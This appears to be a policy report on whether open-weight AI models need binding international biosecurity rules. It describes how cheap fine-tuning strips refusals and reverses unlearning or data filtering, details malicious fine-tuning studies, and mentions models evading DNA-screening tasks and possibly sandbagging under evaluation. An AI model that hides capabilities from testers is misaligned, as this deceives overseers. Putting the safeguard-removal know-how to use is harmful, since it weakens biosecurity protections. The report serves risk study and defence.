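# Open-weight AI models and the case for binding international biosecurity rules

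## What open-weight release is and why biosecurity rules single it out

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are numbers learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. DeepSeek in China and Meta in the United States have published open-weight models. Users of a hosted model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, don't have the weights. They reach the model through the servers of its developer or another provider, which can monitor what they do and cut them off.

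Biosecurity, the work of keeping dangerous organisms and toxins from causing harm by accident or attack, has become one of the main reasons people want to limit open-weight release. They worry that a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that nobody can take the model back once it is public. Some therefore want international rules that apply at release, before anyone downloads the model.

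### Weights and degrees of access

Training an AI model is more expensive than running a copy of it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. A person who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending. They still need computers to run the model, but they don't need the training data or code.

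People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Many releases leave out the data and part of the code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. The weights are enough for this. Licence terms do little to restrain anyone. Chinese military users allegedly worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

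Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access to AI models. At one end is Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, and at the other are models with public weights, data and code. Between them are chat applications, interfaces through which customers' programs can query a model, and services that let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's machines. The step that matters for biosecurity is letting users download the model, because until then someone else controls the computers it runs on.

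Open-weight models are widely used. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Open-weight models are cheap, researchers can study them directly, and hospitals or firms can run them without sending private data to anyone, so limiting their release would take away real benefits.

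### The layers of safeguards on a hosted model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the weights, and others are part of the provider's systems around the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind combines both kinds by training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for attempts to reach dangerous capabilities, and restricting some capabilities to vetted users. OpenAI similarly combines trained refusals, automatic filters and later detection of abuse to guard against hacking.

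Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from 2026, is filtered by classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model writes for restricted biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags either one, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. At launch, the filters blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and in August released the new version to all users at once. In the company's tests, this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, although virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. This update loosened the filter, but a provider that learns of a new attack can tighten one the same way.

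Providers also back up their filters with slower measures. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that staff can study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Providers can also close the accounts of people they catch jailbreaking.

None of this is completely reliable. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) that probably no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. The company instead aims to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect successful ones quickly. This defence works only while someone is monitoring how the model is used.

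### What survives a download

The table follows each layer from the provider's servers to a downloaded copy.

| Layer | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Persists, though a user can supply the material again |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Persist until someone trains them away |
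| Filters on requests and answers | Provider's servers | Gone, unless the downloader chooses to run one |
| Monitoring of use | Provider's servers | Gone |
| User vetting and account bans | Provider's accounts | Gone |
| Later fixes | Provider's servers | Reach only those who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Provider's servers | Impossible for copies that people already hold |

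Only the first two rows describe safeguards that stay with the model file when someone downloads it. Trained refusals are the weaker of the two, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo these refusals, and that even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens them by accident. Filtering the training data protects better, because a user cannot trick the model into revealing what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, a filtered model can still work with dangerous information that a user gives it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove it by altering the weights, and developers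 have so far found strong resistance hard to achieve.

Tse and colleagues' framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so a qualification they add deserves weight. The largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now keeps the direct risk mostly with well-resourced actors. But a model's safeguards have to be removed only once. A skilled team can publish the altered version, and people who could never have done the work themselves can download it and rent computers to run it. Model size is therefore a more reliable barrier to altering a model than to using a copy that someone else has altered.

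### Why an obedient model is enough for misuse

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. The case for biosecurity limits does not depend on alignment being hard, because a user with bad aims can do great harm even with a model that has no aims of its own. Shah and colleagues call this misuse, where the adversary is the user, and distinguish it from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system.

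Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the argument at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He begins by supposing that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems do what humans want. He then argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have had both. Somebody able to release a plague has probably spent years in training and has a career to lose, while most people with murderous intentions lack the skill and patience. Some groups have had both, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but in Amodei's account a contagious agent was beyond even their abilities. A sufficiently capable model would supply the missing ability by guiding an ordinary person through a long procedure and helping when something went wrong, much as technical support helps a customer with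 a broken computer. If enough people use such a model, he expects that one of them will eventually have the motive.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make an argument with the same structure. They argue that an AI system that reliably serves human goals will serve malicious goals too. They consider a hypothetical AI that is better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, and they fear it could be misused to seize power. Their paper therefore supports the logic of the biosecurity argument but does not discuss pathogens.

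Training a model to refuse such requests is a reasonable safeguard when the model is hosted, because the developer holds the weights and the user does not. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and decide how it should behave. Good alignment methods then work for the downloader as well as the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

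Two of Amodei's steps are open to doubt, including the last. Amodei concedes that people who want to kill may not choose biology, because an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and takes months of careful work, which may be more than most such people can manage. Amodei answers that patient, ideologically driven terrorists exist and that a single success could kill millions. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but not an estimate of how likely an attack is. Amodei also runs a company that sells hosted models and competes with open-weight ones, which is a reason to judge the argument by its steps rather than by Amodei's standing.

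The other doubtful step is the claim that models supply the missing ability. Uplift is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from using a model. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. It wrote that a later model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but fell short of replacing the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. These are a developer's judgments of its own hosted models. They bear on open weights because of the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to match a capability of the best hosted models. Bengio and colleagues put this lag at under a year on prominent tests.

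Biological attacks are also harder to recover from than other kinds of misuse. A software company can fix a flaw after an attack and distribute a patch, but a contagious agent spreads by itself, and detection, vaccination and treatment must all be organised across large populations. Amodei therefore expects prevention to remain the main line of defence.

### Release in one direction only

Removable safeguards would be a smaller problem if the developer of an open-weight model could correct a mistake after release, as the developer of a hosted model can. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two hosted models, Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, apparently over a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in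 real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken, but whether or not it was, it took effect at once and the government could reverse it.

No order could fully withdraw a model whose weights are public. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but that release can't be reversed.

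Because open-weight release is permanent, a developer or regulator has to judge in advance whether a model will stay safe, even against methods of altering it that nobody has yet invented. A harmless model withheld by mistake can be released later, but a dangerous one cannot be recalled once published. This favours caution but does not settle the question, because users also value permanence. In June, every foreign customer of Fable 5 lost the model because of one government's decision. A hospital or ministry that runs its own copy of an open-weight model does not face that risk.

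A rule on release would also not cover theft. Anyone who stole the weights of a hosted model could run it without filters or monitoring, just as a downloader could. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft by December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### General language models and biological AI tools

Open-weight models include both general language models and biological AI tools. General language models, such as DeepSeek's, answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. Biological AI tools learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. Two well-known examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the Arc Institute's Evo 2, which models and generates DNA sequences. Researchers can download the weights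 of both.

The argument from motive and ability fits language models best, because they can explain a procedure to someone who does not understand it. A biological tool returns a structure or a sequence, which is of little use to a person who cannot judge it or make it in a laboratory. Its danger lies more in what it might add for people who already have the skill. Unlike a language model, it also cannot refuse a request in conversation, so protection inside the weights depends largely on the choice of training data. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

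A rule written with chatbots in mind could therefore miss the biological tools, and a rule on future releases comes too late for those already public. A language model can also operate a biological tool for a user who could not, if it has a suitable "harness", the software that lets a model run programs and act by itself. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, sees much of the danger in the harness.

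### What "binding international rule" means

Z.AI held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 until vetted security partners had tested it and safety evaluations were complete. No law required this, and a company can rewrite even a careful policy when a competitor gains ground. Amodei fears the same could happen to biological filters, which account for close to 5% of the cost of producing answers in some of Anthropic's models, because any company could save money by dropping them.

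A voluntary norm is a standard that several companies or governments endorse without legal consequences. The February 2025 Paris AI summit declaration had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, although it helps developers comply with the AI Act, which is law.

A government's laws bind only those within its jurisdiction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices, and the EU's AI Act similarly applies across 27 countries. But a developer outside these jurisdictions can still publish weights on a server outside them, and people inside can download them.

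In this report, a binding international rule is an obligation that states accept towards one another under international law, normally by treaty, and then impose on the developers they control. A government could not drop such an obligation, as it could a policy, without answering to the other parties. The rule could be a ban, but it might only require developers to test a model in a certain way before publishing it, or to notify other governments. The treaties against biological weapons offer a precedent. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biosecurity may be one narrow area where restraint is possible, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

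Somebody who has to decide whether to support such a rule, and what to put in it, has seven questions to answer.

1. What can the model do once its safeguards are off? A safeguards-off test examines the model as a downloader could have it, without filters or refusals.
2. Would that ability help anyone cause a biological attack, given everything else that an attack requires?
3. How much risk would the release add? This is the marginal risk, and its size depends on the baseline, meaning the set of existing tools against which one measures it. The benefits of release belong in the same calculation.
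4. Where should the release threshold lie, the level of capability or risk above which developers may not publish weights, or may do so only under conditions?
5. Do restrictions still achieve anything if one country goes on releasing? Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that holding back American developers would probably not keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.
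6. What legal form should the rule take, and what would persuade the states whose companies release models to join?
7. How could the parties check compliance, and what could they still do after a dangerous release?

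## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

Developers who publish weights often report the share of dangerous requests their model refuses. That figure applies only to the model as released, and anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model. Whoever decides whether to allow the release therefore needs to know what an altered version could do. A safeguards-off test measures this. Testers switch off the filters and train the model to stop refusing, and in the most demanding tests they also train it to be as good as possible at the harmful task.

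### Why fine-tuning undoes refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers of leading models use trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in this stage, then far fewer examples to train the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. This later training changes which answers the model tends to give but removes little of its knowledge.

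*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, begins with a quotation from earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. This is quick because the biological knowledge is already in the model, which only has to learn to comply. Compliance learned from a few examples carries over to other requests.

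In a test, OpenAI removed the safeguards from gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. The model kept its general ability, including its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

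### How little it takes

In the best-known example, a 2024 study recounted in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Newer models are not much harder to alter. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that this took a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports tests on several small open-weight models, each fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. After fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters (weights), refused less than 30% of harmful requests, and attacks on it succeeded more than 70% of the time. The safeguards of larger models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with up to 14 billion parameters, failed in the same way.

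The largest open-weight models are harder to alter, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, but most people who want an altered model can download one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Refusal training still has some value after release because many users run the official version unaltered. But a regulator should assume that this training offers almost no protection against someone who has decided to misuse the model.

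### Hosted models that customers can fine-tune

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, uses these results to argue against limits on open weights. The ten-example attack worked on both Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. Most commercial providers sell this kind of fine-tuning access. Gomes therefore thinks a rule against publishing weights does not fix the underlying weakness and may push users towards unsupervised channels. European law has a related gap, because someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes so little computing power that it would not count.

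Gomes is right that a provider that let any customer fine-tune its most capable model on any data would give up much of the protection that hosting offers. But the altered model stays on the provider's machines. The provider can inspect the training examples, test the model before the customer uses it, keep filtering its answers and close the customer's account. It can also go back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI did this after a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

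The objection is therefore a good reason to widen a biosecurity rule. If developers must test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing its weights, providers should have to run similar tests before letting customers fine-tune an equally capable hosted model. The objection is a weaker reason to exempt published weights, because they have none of the controls that a provider keeps over a hosted model.

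### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out the most harm a skilled attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, data on the harmful subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two versions, using OpenAI's best internal methods.

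The researchers worked in two domains, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models could improve themselves, but they left this out because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near a dangerous level. In biology, they trained the model not to refuse requests, trained it further on biological tasks and taught it to use a web browser better. In cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems.

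For comparison, the researchers tested three open-weight models from China, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what capabilities an attacker could already download. They also tested OpenAI's o3, using a version without refusals for the biology tests, to see what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

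| Biology test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open-weight models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point above o3, comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
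| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in protocols that are not online | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3, clearly above the other open-weight models |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question. With its refusals removed, the same model did better than the experts, so the zero did not measure its ability. The model was weaker at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training specifically for that task.

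SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI's summary that the altered model stayed below o3 therefore holds for its own tests, but less clearly for SecureBio's. The results were clearer in cybersecurity, where training barely helped, the model stayed below o3, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

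OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and it published the weights.

The study's weaknesses bias its results in different directions. The researchers did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens the case that its release added little risk. Other weaknesses could have hidden a real danger. The training sets were small, the model had only basic tools, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. An attacker with specialised software, or with methods not yet invented in 2025, might have made the model more capable. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous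 work, so the scores don't directly measure how much the model would help with a real attack.

OpenAI was also testing its own product, although it took feedback from outside groups. Its result applies to one model, measured against what was available in August 2025. OpenAI warned in the study that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. The method still applies to later releases, and a regulator could ask any developer to repeat it.

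### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

If downloaders can undo refusals this easily, developers need safeguards that are harder to remove. Researchers have tried to build them by hardening the model against fine-tuning, suppressing its dangerous knowledge after training, and keeping that knowledge out of the training data.

Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on the model during training in the hope that the safeguard will survive real ones, but the results have been poor. O'Brien and colleagues left the best-known method of this type out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had found that it struggled to withstand fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Attackers have consistently undone the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the weights),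 and often within fewer.

Unlearning is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model has already acquired. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity, which prevents it from using that knowledge. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, this worked well against ordinary questioning but failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Such quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights and that unlearning had only blocked access to it.

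No method of safeguarding a model is likely to be permanent. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them burdensome. A regulator should therefore ask how much data, skill and money it takes to remove a safeguard.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering does best by that measure. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

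The filter first searched every document for terms common in writing about dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed a little over 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

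The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and they showed no loss of general ability.

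The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood this far longer than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

This is the strongest result for any safeguard that stays in the weights, but measuring resistance in steps can make it seem greater than it is. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes about $50 of computing time, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable text ready and knows how to train a language model, but some attackers have neither the text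 nor the skill.

If the amount of text needed stayed the same, the computing cost would rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times as large would cost about $5,000 to restore. This is a rough estimate, because larger models may need more or less text. Even so, a terrorist group or a well-paid individual could afford it. The need to collect the right text and know how to use it may deter more people than the price.

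O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtering's other weakness, that a user can supply the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, and a user could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against this, but none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

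O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a person could have found the dangerous information with a search engine. This argument is convincing for isolated facts but less so for a long technical task, where a beginner may find the right papers and still not understand how they fit together.

How well filtering works also depends heavily on how the developer does it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed evidence that filtering works better when it removes a whole field of science than when it targets a narrow topic. They add that developers often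 don't say how much data they removed, which makes comparisons difficult. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore poor evidence of safety unless it includes a comparison with an unfiltered version of the model.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, published such a comparison in October 2026, for hacking rather than biology. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its new open-weight model was getting better at exploiting software flaws, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. On Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and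 says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts lowered the new model's score by less than ten points, so the released version still scored almost fifty points higher than Kimi K3.

Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), was the modest one of avoiding open weights that push the limits of hacking capability. The company considered the best hosted models to be still ahead. The disappointing numbers may not carry over to biology. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, and the company built K3.1 Pro on the base of Kimi K3, so its filtering came late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released, and someone who downloaded it and fine-tuned it on security data might recover some of the lost points.

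Researchers are working on an alternative to filtering that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues see an advantage in getting two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for the public.

### Restoring what biological tools never saw

Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for biological AI tools. Developers did this for Evo 2 and for ESM3-open, a protein model trained without a large set of viral proteins.

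*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested how easily fine-tuning could undo the exclusion of viruses from Evo 2's training data. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version on excluded viruses, holding back one species for testing. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single high-end chip, the model predicted that species' genetic sequence about as well as the harmless sequences it had originally trained on.

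A model can predict a sequence well without being able to design something dangerous. Other work has found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes improves some abilities that could be misused. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that no unfiltered Evo 2 exists, so nobody could tell how much ability the filtering had removed or how much of it the fine-tuning had restored.

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, closed this gap with protein models. Using the design of ESM-2, an established family of protein models, they trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some on data without viral proteins. They tested how well each version could fill in missing parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts far apart on the protein chain touch when it folds.

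Filtering weakened the models on viral proteins, and it weakened the larger ones more. Scaling up from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered versions' predictions of the effects of viral mutations only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered versions' predictions. For non-viral proteins the figure was 99%, so legitimate research on other subjects lost almost nothing. But the protection was uneven. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, and for several other virus families filtering barely affected predictions about mutations.

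Excluding proteins from the training data was cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the two abilities that the researchers tried to recover, filling in missing parts and predicting mutations. The most expensive case, for the model with 3 billion parameters, took $47 to $79 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, but biological tools are small compared with language models, and the data that developers exclude often comes from public databases.

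Excluding viral data from a biological tool keeps casual users from getting good results on viruses, but does little against someone who has the sequences and can train a model. A test of such a tool should include fine-tuning it on the excluded data, since a capable attacker would try that first.

### What a sound test needs

A safeguards-off test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed attempt does not prove that it is unable to, because a better attempt might succeed. Careless testing therefore makes a model look safer than it is, which is a concern when the developer running the test also wants to release the model.

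The usual fault is weak elicitation, meaning that testers do not get the best performance out of the model. They may leave some refusals in place, give the model too little time or too few tools, or try one method of fine-tuning and stop when it fails. *TamperBench* (2026), a free software toolkit for such tests, is more systematic. It runs several attacks, some that change the model's weights and others that interfere with its internal activity, and tries many settings for each, because a safeguard can survive an attack at one setting and fail at another. The toolkit also checks whether the altered model is still useful, since a model that complies with everything but writes nonsense poses little threat, and a defence that ruins the model has little value.

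Test results can change even when the weights stay the same. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 in two configurations. One ran on the developer's service with step-by-step reasoning switched on and a filter active, and the other ran the official weights on another company's machines with neither. The results differed so much that Agarwal considers single summary scores too unstable to base policy on. The audit was small, and because the configurations differed in several ways at once, it can't show which difference mattered, but it shows why a test report has to state the exact set-up. Tests of a model that people will download should use the strongest set-up a downloader could assemble.

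Outside testers often can't fully test a model with its safeguards removed, because they don't have the weights. They can question the model through its developer's service and try to jailbreak it, but they can't examine its internals, and they can fine-tune it only if the developer allows that. A government evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability had similar difficulties. NIST, the US standards agency, reported preliminary results from its own AI testing centre and the UK AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testers ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, which made their overall estimate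 less certain. Moonshot, the model's developer, published the weights afterwards.

A binding rule could fix this by giving an independent tester the weights before the public gets them. Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives people partial access first and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. A few weeks of hosted access won't show what fine-tuning can do, but it may expose abilities nobody thought to test for.

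A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. If it deliberately does worse on dangerous tasks, its scores will understate what it can do in real use. Agarwal's audit covers evaluation awareness, which is still unusual in tests of open-weight models. Malicious fine-tuning is a partial remedy because it rewards the model for doing the task as well as it can. Testers can also make their tasks resemble ordinary work and look for unexplained gaps between a model's scores on dangerous subjects and on harmless ones of similar difficulty.

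Methods for altering models keep improving after the weights are public, so a model that barely passes a test now may fail it within a year. Testers should repeat the test when better tools appear, because governments need the result to know what to defend against and to help decide how to treat the next release.

A good test also produces a working copy of the model trained for harm, which is itself a hazard. OpenAI did not release its altered versions of gpt-oss and described its training methods only in general terms. Some company policies already require tests like this before release. If an international rule also required these tests, more organisations would hold such copies, and the rule would have to specify who may keep them and how securely.

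## Judging whether the capability would help someone cause a biological attack

A safeguards-off test measures what a model can do, but an attack also requires someone to want to carry it out, learn how, do the laboratory work, get the materials, produce enough of the agent and release it. A regulator therefore has to judge which of these steps the model makes easier, for whom, and by how much.

### From a test score to an attack

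| Step | What a model could ease | What it leaves hard |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Very little | Few people want to kill on a large scale, and fewer would work at it for months |
| Knowledge | Finding, explaining and combining published science | Telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one |
| Hands-on skill | Advice when an experiment fails | Technique that people learn by practice and by watching others |
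| Materials | Working out what the work requires | Getting supplies, equipment and a place to work without attracting attention |
| Production | Finding faults in a process | Making enough of an agent without ruining it or infecting oneself |
| Release | Planning | Carrying it out, with little chance to rehearse |

An attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. If five steps are difficult and a person has an even chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. A model that made one step certain would double this to about 6%, while a model that raised the chance at every step to 70% would raise the total to 17%. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, because someone who is good at one is often good at the next. But the arithmetic shows how a large gain in knowledge could lead to only a small gain in completed attacks, and why modest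 help at every step could matter more.

Whether a capability would help also depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, sorts attackers by technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers often leave these assumptions vague, and Zhang wants them to state which attacker they are assuming before they test. We can infer little about state laboratories from evidence about beginners. A lone beginner lacks most of what the right-hand column of the table lists, and a model can't supply it. A state laboratory already has staff, equipment and materials, so a model could only make it faster or give it better ideas.

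### What biology benchmarks measure

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and failed experiments in virology but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Expert virologists get about 22% of the questions right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 the leading model did better than 94% of them, even within their own specialities.

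Open-weight models have since outscored the experts too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the open-weight model Beam, compares 13 open-weight models on four sets of text questions. Each model was tested three times on each set, without tools.

| Test | What it asks about | Expert reference | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
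| World-Class Biology | Interpreting research findings | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text questions only | Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

The weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, well above the experts. The comparison with experts is rough, because on some of these tests each expert answered only selected questions suited to their field. The VCT figures also exclude the 172 of 279 questions that need an image, although much laboratory work involves judging by eye whether something is healthy.

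The same developer also tested models working by themselves with software. In one task, the model had to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. Three of the 13 models passed on every attempt, and 11 solved all ten problems at least once. The models did worse at a task that involved getting past DNA suppliers' screening, where the best average score was 46.2%. Nobody made any DNA in either task, and ten problems are too few to predict much about how the models would do on others.

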